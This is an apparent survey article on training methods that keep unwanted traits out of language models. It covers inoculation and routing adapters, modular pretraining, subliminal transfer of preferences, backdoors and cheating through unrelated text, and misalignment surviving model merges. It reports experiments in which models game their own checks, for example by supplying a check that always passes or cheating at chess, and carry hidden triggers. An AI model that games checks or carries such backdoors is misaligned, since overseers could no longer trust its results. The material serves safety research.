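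Real training differs from the toy model in other ways. The data usually contain both a wanted trait and an unwanted one, and an adapter may learn the wanted trait in a form that works only while its partner is active. Behaviour need not be proportional to the change in the weights, so half the change could produce nearly all of the trait or almost none. In reinforcement learning, the adapters influence which examples the model produces and learns from. Developers can rarely label every example of the trait.

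### Freezing one adapter

Riché and colleagues tested inoculation adapters, which they freeze during training and then discard, in nine set-ups with models from five families. Each set-up paired a trait to keep with a trait to suppress. In one, they trained a model on reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. They wanted it to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned.

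The inoculation adapter was trained on 5,000 ordinary chat requests with replies rewritten to be egregiously misaligned. A new adapter was trained alongside it on the French sports advice. When tested without the inoculation adapter, the new adapter was less misaligned than a model trained with inoculation prompting, and it used French about as often.

In most set-ups, attaching the frozen adapter lowered the error at the start of training, as the toy model predicts. The adapter has to carry the right trait, since a random adapter of the same size gave about the same results as ordinary training.

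In several set-ups, a frozen adapter trained on an unrelated trait weakened both the wanted and the unwanted trait, which the toy model does not predict. It suppressed the unwanted trait less than the proper inoculation adapter did. Riché and colleagues suggest that the new adapter may have learned the traits in a form that depends on the frozen adapter's presence. If so, an adapter trained while an unrelated one is active may behave differently on its own.

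Inoculation adapters can also suppress abilities that a prompt cannot elicit. In another set-up, all the training answers were in French encoded with a letter-shifting cipher, and the model could not use the cipher on request. Ordinary training began to teach it the cipher, and inoculation prompting did not prevent this. With an inoculation adapter that supplied the cipher, the model learned to answer in plain French without reliably learning to encode, although the training answers contained no unencoded French.

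The method also weakens the wanted trait, so Riché and colleagues tried two versions with gates. For an input x, the gated version replaces the frozen adapter's output BAx with

B(g(x) ⊙ Ax)

where g(x) is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each rank, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gates learn during training when to turn the frozen adapter down. The complementary version also multiplies the new adapter's internal values by 1 − g(x), so the new adapter is most active where the frozen one is least active.

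The comparison below averages results over the nine set-ups for the two traits and three for backdoors. Preventative steering, a similar method, adds a fixed direction to the model's activations during training.

| Version | Unwanted trait | Wanted trait | Accidental backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Strongest suppression | Weaker than with prompting or steering | None detected beyond the untrained model's |
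| Gated | Stronger suppression than steering | About the same as with steering | Weak ones in one set-up |
| Complementary gates | About the same as steering | About the same as ordinary training | Clear ones in two set-ups |

Riché and colleagues looked for backdoors using system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. Inoculation prompting left many strong backdoors, and even the version with complementary gates left weaker ones. An automated auditor also searched for harmful replies in 20 conversations with each of several models. Its most effective prompts did not significantly raise misalignment above the untrained model's level in either the plain or the gated version. The researchers call this weak evidence, and the search did not use the version with complementary gates.

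The sizes of these advantages are uncertain because results varied greatly between set-ups and the confidence intervals for the averages are wide. Three of the nine set-ups were also designed to be difficult for inoculation prompting, which favours the adapters. But the comparison favours prompting in four others, where the researchers reported only the best of three prompts and used the first inoculation adapter they trained.

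### Routing the trait into an adapter that will be deleted

An inoculation adapter needs its own training data before the main training begins. GRAFT, a method from Ward and colleagues, instead trains the adapter that will absorb the trait at the same time as the one the developer keeps. It adds two small networks of equal size, a RETAIN adapter for wanted behaviour and a FORGET adapter for the trait, to every block of a frozen base model. The developer deletes the FORGET adapter after training.

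An automatic labeller flags some examples of reward hacking but misses others. If g stands for an adapter's own gradients summed over a group of examples, the updates follow

g_R = g(unflagged) + 0 · g(flagged) + g(anchor)

g_F = g(unflagged) + 2 · g(flagged)

up to a common constant. Both adapters are active when the model produces the flagged and unflagged examples. The factor of 2 makes up for the missing update to RETAIN, so a flagged example has about as much total influence as it would without routing. The anchor examples train RETAIN with FORGET switched off, which gives it practice at working alone.

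In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B learned through reinforcement learning to solve puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target. It returned both a solution and the code that checked it, so it could cheat by supplying a check that always passed, removing the rule that each number be used once, or substituting an easier puzzle. The labeller flagged only the checks that always passed. The anchor examples were programming problems with no opportunity to cheat.

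With both adapters active, the trained model used such checks in up to 38% of its replies. Deleting FORGET reduced cheating of every kind to an average of 1.6%, below the 4.7% measured before reinforcement learning. The remaining model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than at the start. When both adapters learned from every example and the researchers then deleted FORGET, the model still cheated about 22% of the time. It solved puzzles about as well as the GRAFT model, so the difference in cheating came from routing. The 22% corresponds to the trait left in a when a and b learn together.

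This experiment provides little evidence about cheating that the labeller misses, because the unflagged methods never became common in training. Ward and colleagues suggest that training gives a model little incentive to learn other cheats when one already earns full reward.

Experiments with the much smaller SmolLM2-135M provide a better test. In one of six simple tasks, the model named the colours of objects and earned extra reward for words such as "actually" and "indeed", but the labeller missed "indeed". In some tasks, GRAFT models learned both flagged and unflagged cheats, and deleting FORGET reduced both to about zero. The anchor examples in these tasks also penalised RETAIN for flagged cheating, so the experiments did not test routing alone.

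The choice of labels can matter a lot. When the researchers swapped the flagged and unflagged forms of cheating in an addition task, the final model cheated about 60% of the time. Without anchor examples, performance fell to near zero in two of the six tasks, perhaps because FORGET had learned skills that RETAIN needed.

Ward and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks, half of which contained cheating. They labelled only 20% of the cheating attempts. The toy model suggests that so few labels should not help much. If the labels cover a share q of the trait's examples, a learns only from the remaining 1 − q. With double weight on the labelled examples, b learns in proportion to (1 − q) + 2q, or 1 + q. Training then ends at

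a = (1 − q)/2

For q = 0.2, this gives a = 0.4, not far below the 0.5 expected without routing.

When the prompt told the models to cheat, the GRAFT model, which was trained with routing, cheated on none of 99 new tasks. The model trained without routing cheated on about 80%, and the untrained model on about 30%. The GRAFT result is still compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3%.

One possible explanation is inoculation, in which FORGET already supplies the trait when both adapters learn from unlabelled cheating. Another is absorption, in which unlabelled examples mostly strengthen the features FORGET already has instead of creating new ones in RETAIN. GRAFT outperformed a frozen inoculation adapter trained on the same labelled examples, which suggests that inoculation is not the whole explanation. Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for absorption as weak.

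The advantage was also much less clear under ordinary prompts. Models trained with most methods then cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the model trained without routing solved more tasks honestly than the one trained with GRAFT. Each method had only one training run.

### Modules that share a trainable core

GRAFT keeps the base model frozen. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient routing to pretraining, when the shared weights must also learn. Its method, GRAM, gives a new language model one small removable module for each sensitive subject, such as virology. The rest of the model is the core.

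On virology text, both the core and the virology module are active. The module always learns from the text, and the core learns from it with probability p. On general text, the core always learns, and sometimes a randomly chosen module is active and learns too. This trains the core to work with or without the modules.

The choice of p involves a trade-off. In the toy model, with a as the core and b as the module, b learns from every example and a from a share p of them, so training ends at

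a = p/(1 + p)

At p = 0 the core learns none of the subject, at p = 0.5 it learns a third, and at p = 1 it learns half. A higher p makes the full model better at the subject, but more of the subject remains after the module is deleted. Roland and colleagues used p = 0.3 for a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories and p = 0.5 for an 800-million-parameter model trained on web text, code and scientific papers. Similarly, too much random activation of modules on general text harms both general performance and performance on the subjects to be kept.

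The compute ratio measures each model's performance against that of an ordinary model trained on all the data. A ratio of 0.6 means that a model predicts text in a subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. On the children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics whose modules were active, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained only on the permitted topics. On one topic without its module, GRAM scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for the separate models. Much of what remains after a module is deleted is general knowledge of language that a model can learn from other stories.

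The 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Its results were again close to those of separately trained models. When Roland and colleagues removed half the labels, GRAM's average ratio on deleted subjects was 0.60. Filtering the training data gave 0.85, because the unlabelled virology papers stayed in the general data. The researchers kept all of GRAM's modules active on unlabelled text, and they think each module absorbed most of the material on its subject.

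Roland and colleagues also compared GRAM with LoRA adapters trained one subject at a time on a frozen core. With a single subject active, the two methods performed similarly. With all four active, GRAM's virology score stayed the same, while the summed LoRA adapters did worse in every subject. GRAM had not been trained with all four modules active on labelled data either, and the researchers have no clear explanation for the difference.

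The separation held in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models without the virology module fell further behind ordinary models of the same size at predicting virology text, although the two largest sizes had only one run each. Larger models still predicted this text better than smaller ones. Roland and colleagues say in their summary that Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models.

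GRAM's results concern knowledge, measured by how well a model predicts text. A persona or a habit of cheating may be harder to confine, because it can appear in text on any subject. Roland and colleagues did not test whether the separation remains after the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

### Learning a trait from unrelated text

One adapter can affect another, even if the two are never active at the same time, when a developer uses a model with the first adapter to write training data for the second. The text may openly show the first adapter's habits, like the goblins in OpenAI's reused replies. When a trait passes through text with no apparent connection to it, the effect is called *subliminal learning*.

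Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this effect in July 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) largely follows their procedure. A teacher model receives a system prompt such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and separators, and train a student model on the remaining 10,000 examples. The student starts from the same base model but never sees the cat prompt. The researchers then ask it questions such as what its favourite animal is.

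In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the teacher model had a preference for wolves. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers, and a student with a rank-32 LoRA adapter mentioned them in 50.4%.

Cloud and colleagues' theory explains why a shared starting point matters. In simplified form, let θ be the base model's weights and θ + δ the teacher's, where δ is small. For a given input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A student that starts at θ and learns to match the teacher's output takes a first step of

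Δθ = ηJᵀJδ

The dot product of this step with δ is η‖Jδ‖², which is never negative. So the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input, and usually moves partly towards it. If the teacher's change δ came from training on cat stories, a step in that direction also tends to make the student better at cat stories, even if the inputs are numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

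Sibling adapters meet this condition. The calculation covers only small changes and gives the direction in which the student moves, so it does not predict how strongly the trait will appear.

### How much a shared base matters

Several experiments found no transfer between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested cat, dog and tiger preferences in both directions between OLMo and Qwen models. After training on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher, a Qwen student named cats 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0%. Most of the other results were also close to or below the untrained model's.

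More training data can reveal a weak effect. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named them in a few per cent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training.

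The most systematic challenge to the shared-base condition is Tang, Anand and Paulo's *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They used small Pythia models, which let them match or vary the starting weights and the order of pretraining data separately. They counted a run as transfer if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs showing transfer | Median rise in those runs |
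|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer was statistically significant in every row, so a shared start is not necessary, though it makes the effect far stronger in these models. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

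A shared base mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token rather than from finished text. With this method, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students did not consistently learn more from a teacher with the same base. Companies often train small models this way, so using a different base for the student is not a reliable safeguard.

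Nief and colleagues dispute how robust the effect is even with a shared base. In their experiments, it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The rank at which it peaked depended on the trait, at 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, so developers who use LoRA cannot assume that a particular rank is safe. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all the weights of a Pythia model, so the effect cannot be due only to LoRA.

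The system prompt also mattered a lot. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers was trained and tested with the default Qwen system prompt. With an empty system prompt, the rate was 12.9%. For cats and eagles, Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect by switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt. A tester who used another system prompt could easily miss the trait.

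### Skills, backdoors and cheating

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether models with the same base can pass on behaviour more complex than a harmless preference for cats, which a short prompt can produce. They trained one teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the base model's answers scored 26.6%. When the LoRA adapters of both teacher and student changed only the attention layers, accuracy reached 59.8%. A student with a different base model, Nemotron, did not improve.

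They then trained a teacher to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on number sequences it generated, which contained neither names nor French, replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to no other prompts. The rate varied from 15.0% to 38.8% across three students.

These students learned from the teacher's probabilities. A student trained only on the teacher's finished text also picked up the backdoor, replying in French to as many as 17.0% of prompts with women's names. But this required 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000, so a developer who reuses a few thousand replies is unlikely to transfer this particular backdoor by accident.

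Cheating passed from teacher to student more readily. The researchers steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game, then trained three students on 100,000 number sequences the teacher generated, again using the teacher's probabilities. The students cheated or tried to in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for control students.

These results complicate the explanation proposed in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a fixed direction added to the model's internal activity, and the student learns a similar direction. This explanation works well for simple preferences. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained such a direction specifically for letter counting, it reached only 48.8% accuracy. When the correct count was higher than any in its training data, it got every answer wrong,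 while the best student got 11.1% right.

### Detecting the transfer

Removing words related to the trait is not enough to prevent transfer, because number sequences pass that filter. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with Pythia models, the frequencies of individual numbers carried much of the preference. The researchers drew new numbers at random, keeping only how often the teacher used each one as the first number of a reply. These lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

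Other research suggests that the transfer depends on the few places in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), hiding these tokens from the student mostly removes the transfer. A developer can find them only by comparing the teacher with versions that have other traits, which requires some idea of what to look for.

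Students can also acquire traits other than the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), training on a teacher's numbers often made related traits more likely as well as the teacher's own, so testing only for the teacher's trait could miss some of the change. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to look for acquired traits in the student's LoRA update by comparing the update with directions that represent particular words in the base model. The method doesn't require the training data, so it could help someone who has only the finished adapter.

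## What happens to a trait when its adapter is merged

How much of a trait survives a merge depends largely on the other adapters. In Zhou and Rodolà's experiments, emergent misalignment survived almost intact when both adapters had it, but nearly vanished when an adapter that had it was merged in equal parts with a harmless one.

### Making adapters of different sizes comparable

Zhou and Rodolà used four published adapters that cause emergent misalignment. For each of two models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one adapter was trained on bad medical advice and one on risky financial advice. Each adapter produced both a narrow trained behaviour (harmful answers in its own field) and broad misalignment on general questions. The base models gave no misaligned answers in either test, so retention is the merged model's rate of misaligned answers divided by the adapter's original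 rate.

An adapter with a large update can dominate a blend even when its share, λ, is small. If the partner's update is five times as large, then at λ = 0.2 it contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit of change and the misaligned adapter only 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. To prevent this, Zhou and Rodolà used norm-matching. In each adapted matrix, they rescaled the partner's update to the size of the misaligned adapter's:

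ΔW2′ = ΔW2 · ‖ΔW1‖ / ‖ΔW2‖

The norm ‖ΔW‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. After this step, a given λ gives the same degree of dilution whichever partner the researchers choose.

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned all the weights of two copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, one to grade how harmful medical prompts are and the other to refuse harmful requests. The two updates were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, but the refusal update was four to five times as large in every block. When the two models were merged in equal proportions under four rules, the merged models still refused 81% to 85% of adversarial requests, compared with 88% for the refusal model alone, but grading accuracy fell from 77% to at most 13%.

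Update size probably does not explain all of this loss. The refusal model had learned from about 29 times as many examples as the grading model, so Choudhary and colleagues retrained it on a set as small as the grading set, which made its update smaller. Grading accuracy still stayed at 10.5% or less under three of the four merging rules. It rose to 20% under the fourth, DARE followed by TIES, but refusals fell to 29%. They did not try a norm-matched merge, which would have separated the effect of update size from that of weaker refusal training.

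### When both adapters have the trait

Zhou and Rodolà merged the medical adapter with the financial one for the same base model. The two had learned different narrow behaviours but the same broad misalignment. For comparison, they also merged one of the two with a harmless adapter. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained after each merge.

| Base model and partner | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 |
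|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen, harmless partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama, harmless partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | ≤1% | 0% |

For the misaligned pairs, retention is the merged model's rate of misaligned answers divided by the weighted average of the two adapters' rates. If one adapter gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and the other 20%, the average for an equal merge would be 30%, so a merged rate of 28.5% would be a retention of 95%.

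A small example shows why a shared trait survives merging. Suppose an update has three components: medical harm, financial harm and general recklessness. The medical adapter is (1, 0, 1) and the financial adapter is (0, 1, 1). Blending them equally gives (0.5, 0.5, 1), which halves each narrow harm but leaves recklessness at full strength. Blending the medical adapter equally with one that has none of these components gives (0.5, 0, 0.5), so recklessness is halved too. The shared component matches Nadaf's finding that separately trained misaligned adapters share an internal direction. If real adapters combine this way, the narrow harms should weaken when two misaligned adapters merge, but Zhou and Rodolà scored only the broad behaviour in those merges.

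The example does not explain why misalignment almost disappears in an equal blend with a harmless partner, since half of the recklessness component remains. The update must have little effect on the model's behaviour until it reaches a certain strength. This varies between traits. In *Persona Cartography*, scaling a personality adapter changed its trait fairly steadily.

Nadaf found that misalignment did not build up when four misaligned adapters were added together, although a common direction might suggest that it would. Nadaf trained the adapters on harmful data from different subjects, added them at full strength, and measured how much the log-probability of sample misaligned answers rose above the base model's. The sum raised it less than three of the four adapters did alone.

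Nadaf also trained one adapter on all four subjects together. It raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2, compared with 115.6 for the sum. But an adapter trained on harmless data from four subjects raised it by 115.2, so most of the rise reflects fine-tuning of any kind. When Nadaf also accounted for the log-probability of aligned answers, the sum favoured misaligned answers more than the jointly trained adapter did. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which of the two is more dangerous.

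### When the partner lacks the trait

When a harmful adapter was merged with a harmless one, broad misalignment faded before the narrow harm that the training had taught. For Qwen's medical adapter, the retention rates of the two traits differed by 8 percentage points at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.4, the merged model kept 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the narrow harm.

Zhou and Rodolà compared retention of the two behaviours in all four adapters at seven mixing weights. Retention was significantly higher for the narrow harm in 22 of the 28 comparisons, and significantly higher for the broad misalignment in none. Most of the other six were at λ = 0.1, where neither behaviour had faded much, or at high λ, where both had almost gone. Merging the Llama adapters with two other partners, one trained on mathematics and one on retrieving information, gave the same pattern.

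The gap varied a lot. When the partner was a random update of matching size and the mixing weight λ was 0.25, Qwen's medical adapter kept 38% of its broad misalignment and 67% of its narrow harm. Qwen's financial adapter kept 87% and 88% of each, respectively.

This order of fading can mislead a tester. As a hypothetical example, suppose an adapter gives misaligned answers to 40% of general questions and 60% of medical ones. With the retention rates measured at λ = 0.4, the merged model would do so for about 4% of general questions and 22% of medical ones. If a tester asks 50 general questions and the answers are independent, the probability of seeing no misaligned answer is

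0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13

The test would therefore miss the misalignment about 13% of the time, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the medical advice was safe too. With fifty medical questions, the chance of seeing no misaligned answer would be about 4 in a million, but a tester who does not know the adapter's subject would not know to ask about medicine.

Different starting rates could explain part of such a gap. Suppose merging lowered the log-odds of both behaviours by the same amount. If the narrow rate fell from 60% to 22%, a retention of 37%, the broad rate would fall from 40% to about 11%, a retention of 28%. The measured retention for the broad behaviour was only 10%, so in this example an equal shift explains about a third of the gap.

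Zhou and Rodolà also merged adapters without norm-matching, as most developers would. When they merged in the mathematics adapter, the narrow harm still outlasted the broad misalignment at all five mixing weights they tried. The retrieval adapter, which had a strongly aligning effect, removed both behaviours even when its share was only 10%. With norm-matching, it had diluted them gradually, so the size of its update probably contributed. A merge can make a harmful adapter safe, but a developer would have to test for the narrow harm to know whether the merge had removed it.

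The evidence comes from only four adapters, all LoRA, in two subjects. Zhou and Rodolà wrote the financial questions themselves by adapting the published medical ones, and they advise readers who distrust the financial set to rely mainly on the medical results. A language model judged every answer. Its judgments of whether an answer was misaligned agreed well with those of a second model (a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) and those of one human who scored 62 answers (0.80). Changing the judge's score thresholds left 19 to 22 of the 28 comparisons significant and reversed none, so the order does not depend on the choice of thresholds.

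### Whether the weights explain the order

One possible explanation is that broad misalignment depends on many small weight changes, which merging easily disrupts. Zhou and Rodolà tested this without merging in a second adapter. They deleted part of one adapter's update, keeping either its largest entries or the same number of randomly chosen entries. Each table cell shows how much broad misalignment remained, followed by how much of the narrow harm remained.

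| Share of entries kept | Qwen, largest | Qwen, random | Llama, largest | Llama, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 82% / 94% | 48% / 67% | 115% / 105% | 36% / 59% |
| 50% | 88% / 94% | 1% / 7% | 87% / 99% | 1% / 6% |
| 25% | 74% / 86% | 0% / 0% | 57% / 80% | 0% / 1% |

Keeping only the largest quarter of the entries preserved most of both behaviours, so the misalignment does not come from the small changes. Values above 100% mean the pruned adapter was slightly more misaligned than the original.

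Zhou and Rodolà then repeated the random deletions at five densities, with three random selections at each. In all 30 cases, a larger share of the narrow harm remained than of the broad misalignment. With 60% of the entries left, Qwen kept about 30% of the narrow harm and Llama about 20%, but neither kept more than about 10% of the broad misalignment. They conclude that the update stores the narrow behaviour redundantly, so that many different subsets of the entries can produce it, but does not store the broad behaviour this way.

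A simpler explanation is that the update loses strength, and perhaps broad misalignment needs a stronger update than the narrow harm does. Deleting a random half of an update's entries halves its expected effect, unless the remaining entries are scaled up, as in DARE. The results of random deletion are close to those of dilution by the same amount. In Qwen, 48% of the broad misalignment remained after random deletion of a quarter of the entries, and 51% remained when a harmless partner made up a quarter of the blend. For Llama, the figures were 36% and 30%. At one half, both methods left about 1% in either model. Zhou and Rodolà also report that scaling an adapter down, with no partner, gave results in the same direction.

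Horoi and colleagues found a comparable difference within trained skills. Their merged models still got easy examples right but mostly forgot the difficult ones that the separate models had memorised late in training. When they trained small language models on seven tasks for 2,048 steps instead of 256, the separate models' average accuracy rose from 78.2% to 81.9%, but merged accuracy fell by at least 2.4 percentage points under every merging rule except plain averaging. The effect of long training was worse with LoRA. Retention may therefore depend on how long a developer trained each adapter as well as on what it learned.

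### An ability that merging did not rebuild

Merging can also fail to produce an ability that joint training would. Zhou and Rodolà studied activation oracles, which are adapters that let a model answer questions about another model's internal activity. One adapter was trained to classify the activity, another to answer questions about system prompts, and a third on both tasks together.

Each oracle had to find a secret word that a target model had learned to conceal, a task none of them had trained on. On Qwen3-8B, the jointly trained oracle found the word in 23.7% of cases, while neither of the separately trained oracles exceeded 9.5%. Merges of those two scored between 6.2% and 12.6% across all the merging rules and weights tested. On classification, the best merge kept 84% of the joint oracle's gain over guessing, but on secret words it kept only 53% of the joint oracle's success rate.

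To see whether better weights could help, Zhou and Rodolà looked for the combination of the two separate updates that comes closest to the joint one. This means choosing α and β to minimise

‖ΔW_joint − αΔW1 − βΔW2‖²

The solution is the projection of the joint update onto the plane that contains the two separate updates. If the separate updates are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the joint update is (1, 1, 2), the closest combination is (1, 1, 0), because no choice of α and β can produce the third component. This combination captures (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 4), or 33%, of the joint update's squared length.

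The real figures were similar. The closest combination captured 37% of the joint update on Qwen3-8B and 30% on Gemma-2-9B. Choosing α and β separately for each adapted matrix raised the figures only to 40% and 33%.

A low capture alone does not show that the missing part matters. In *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space*, adapters that had learned the same trait from different random starts had almost orthogonal updates, so one could capture almost none of the other. Zhou and Rodolà therefore tested the missing part. With only that part applied, the model never found a secret word. When they gradually added it back to the closest combination on Qwen3-8B, the success rate rose almost linearly from 9.7% to 23.7%.

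This shows that the joint oracle depends on the missing part, but another adapter might produce the same ability with a different update. The projection argument covers only weighted sums. TIES deletes individual entries, so its result can lie outside the plane, although the TIES merges in this experiment did no better. The argument also doesn't rule out new behaviour in merged models, since two small shifts can add up to cross a threshold.

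### How much the merge rule matters

Zhou and Rodolà applied five rules to the same adapters. Magnitude pruning keeps only the largest entries of each update, and DARE-TIES applies DARE's random deletions before TIES. Each cell again shows retention of broad misalignment first and narrow harm second.

| Rule | Qwen, λ = 0.1 | Qwen, λ = 0.25 | Qwen, λ = 0.4 | Llama, λ = 0.1 | Llama, λ = 0.25 | Llama, λ = 0.4 |
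|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 85% / 85% | 36% / 57% | 5% / 28% | 63% / 82% | 25% / 53% | 7% / 12% |
| DARE | 86% / 85% | 50% / 66% | 7% / 33% | 71% / 87% | 38% / 60% | 9% / 17% |
| Magnitude pruning | 76% / 82% | 37% / 57% | 5% / 20% | 70% / 87% | 20% / 41% | 2% / 11% |
| TIES | 48% / 66% | 19% / 44% | 1% / 9% | 39% / 65% | 20% / 29% | 0% / 4% |
| DARE-TIES | 55% / 73% | 25% / 48% | 2% / 18% | 37% / 73% | 15% / 36% | 5% / 5% |

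Linear merging and DARE generally preserved the most of both behaviours, and the two rules that use TIES preserved the least. Small differences in the table may be noise, because these tests used about 480 answers each, compared with about 1,400 in the main experiment. The results for linear merging also differ by up to 15 percentage points between these tests and the main experiment at the same λ.

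The sign vote in TIES probably explains much of the loss, because it discards one of two opposing changes, while linear merging lets both contribute. This does not make TIES a safety feature. On Qwen at λ = 0.25, switching from linear merging to TIES cut broad misalignment from 36% to 19% of its original level, but 44% of the narrow harm remained.

TIES does relatively better at preserving ordinary skills. In *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) merged models that specialised in following instructions, mathematics, languages, coding and safety. Across eight base models, task arithmetic (which is close to linear merging) kept 87.2% of the specialists' performance on average, TIES kept 84.8% and DARE kept 83.1%. He and colleagues tuned the strength of these merges on separate validation tasks, whereas Zhou and Rodolà compared the rules at fixed mixing weights. Tuning could make up for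 some of what TIES removes, but it might also restore an unwanted trait that the fixed-weight merge had suppressed.

### Refusals after ordinary merges

Most other research on safety and merging is about refusals of harmful requests. In these studies, merging may dilute a wanted behaviour, and "misaligned" usually means that a model refuses too few harmful requests, not that it has emergent misalignment.

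*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of this kind, using whole models instead of adapters. It measured the share of safe answers to 1,733 unsafe prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 97.9%, and OpenBioLLM, a biology model with much weaker safety behaviour, scored 48.3%. A TIES merge of the two models, tuned by hand for accuracy in biology, scored 89.3%. The unsafe model lowered the merge's score, but it stayed well above 73.1%, the midpoint between their scores.

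When a search program chose the merge settings using only biology questions, the share of safe answers dropped to 79.8%. In another experiment, Hammoud and colleagues merged three models with safety scores of 91.6%, 80.0% and 65.0%. With settings chosen only for skill, the TIES merge scored 49.1%, lower than all three, so a tester cannot assume that a merged model will be at least as safe as the least safe model in it.

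Blending a model with one that has had no safety training has a similar effect. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes blending instruction-tuned models with their own pretrained versions. As the pretrained share grew, scores on a test of toxic language fell to about the pretrained model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, so this kind of merge mainly weakened the models' restraint.

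Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, made 120 merges from three instruction-tuned models, using two partners, four merge rules and five merge strengths. They recorded how often each merged model gave a harmful answer to 400 ordinary harmful prompts.

| Model | Before merging | With a mathematics adapter | With an uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | as low as 9% | up to 61% |
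| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | as low as 7% | up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 51% to 65% with either partner | 51% to 65% with either partner |

The uncensored adapter made Qwen and Llama steadily less safe as its strength grew. The mathematics adapter seemed to make them safer, but Ma and colleagues attribute most of that improvement to errors in scoring copyright prompts. In Mistral, which already answered nearly half of the prompts harmfully, even the mathematics adapter raised the rate of harmful answers. Harmless training data also made a better-aligned model less safe when an adapter trained on general instructions raised Qwen's rate from 20% to 28%.

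The four merge rules gave results within 3.5 percentage points of each other, but each merge added only one update to the instruction-tuned model. With a single update, TIES has no opposing signs to resolve, so the step that probably damages a trait most has no effect. This may explain why the results seem to conflict with Zhou and Rodolà's. The choice of rule should matter more when several adapters are merged together.

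These refusal rates cover only ordinary prompts. Ma and colleagues found that models with similar rates could differ greatly in how well they withstood deliberate attacks.

### Safety-aware merging

Safety-aware methods change the merge so that the merged model still refuses harmful requests. Their developers have tested them mainly on such requests, so good results do not show that these methods would remove emergent misalignment or an unwanted persona.

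Hammoud and colleagues treat safety as one more skill for the merge to preserve. They generate unsafe questions, collect refusals from the models they are about to merge, and do the same with questions and answers in each model's speciality. A search program then chooses the merge settings that minimise

L = L_safety + c · L_skill

where each term measures how badly the merged model predicts the collected answers and c sets the balance. In the biology merge, adding the safety data raised the share of safe answers from 79.8% to 96.0%, and accuracy in biology did not fall. The three-model TIES merge improved from 49.1% to 76.6%. The balance matters. At c = 1 instead of 0.3, safe answers in the biology merge fell to 88.9%, with no gain in accuracy. The method also needs at least one well-aligned model in the group, because the refusals have to come from somewhere.

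For adapters, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, merge only the layers that appear to have lost safety. They first train a separate safety adapter on harmful requests with safe replies. They then subtract the weights of the pretrained model from those of its instruction-tuned version, which gives a rough safety direction for each layer. If a task adapter's update in some layer has too little in common with that direction, they blend it with the safety adapter:

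ΔW_merged = αΔW_task + (1−α)ΔW_safe

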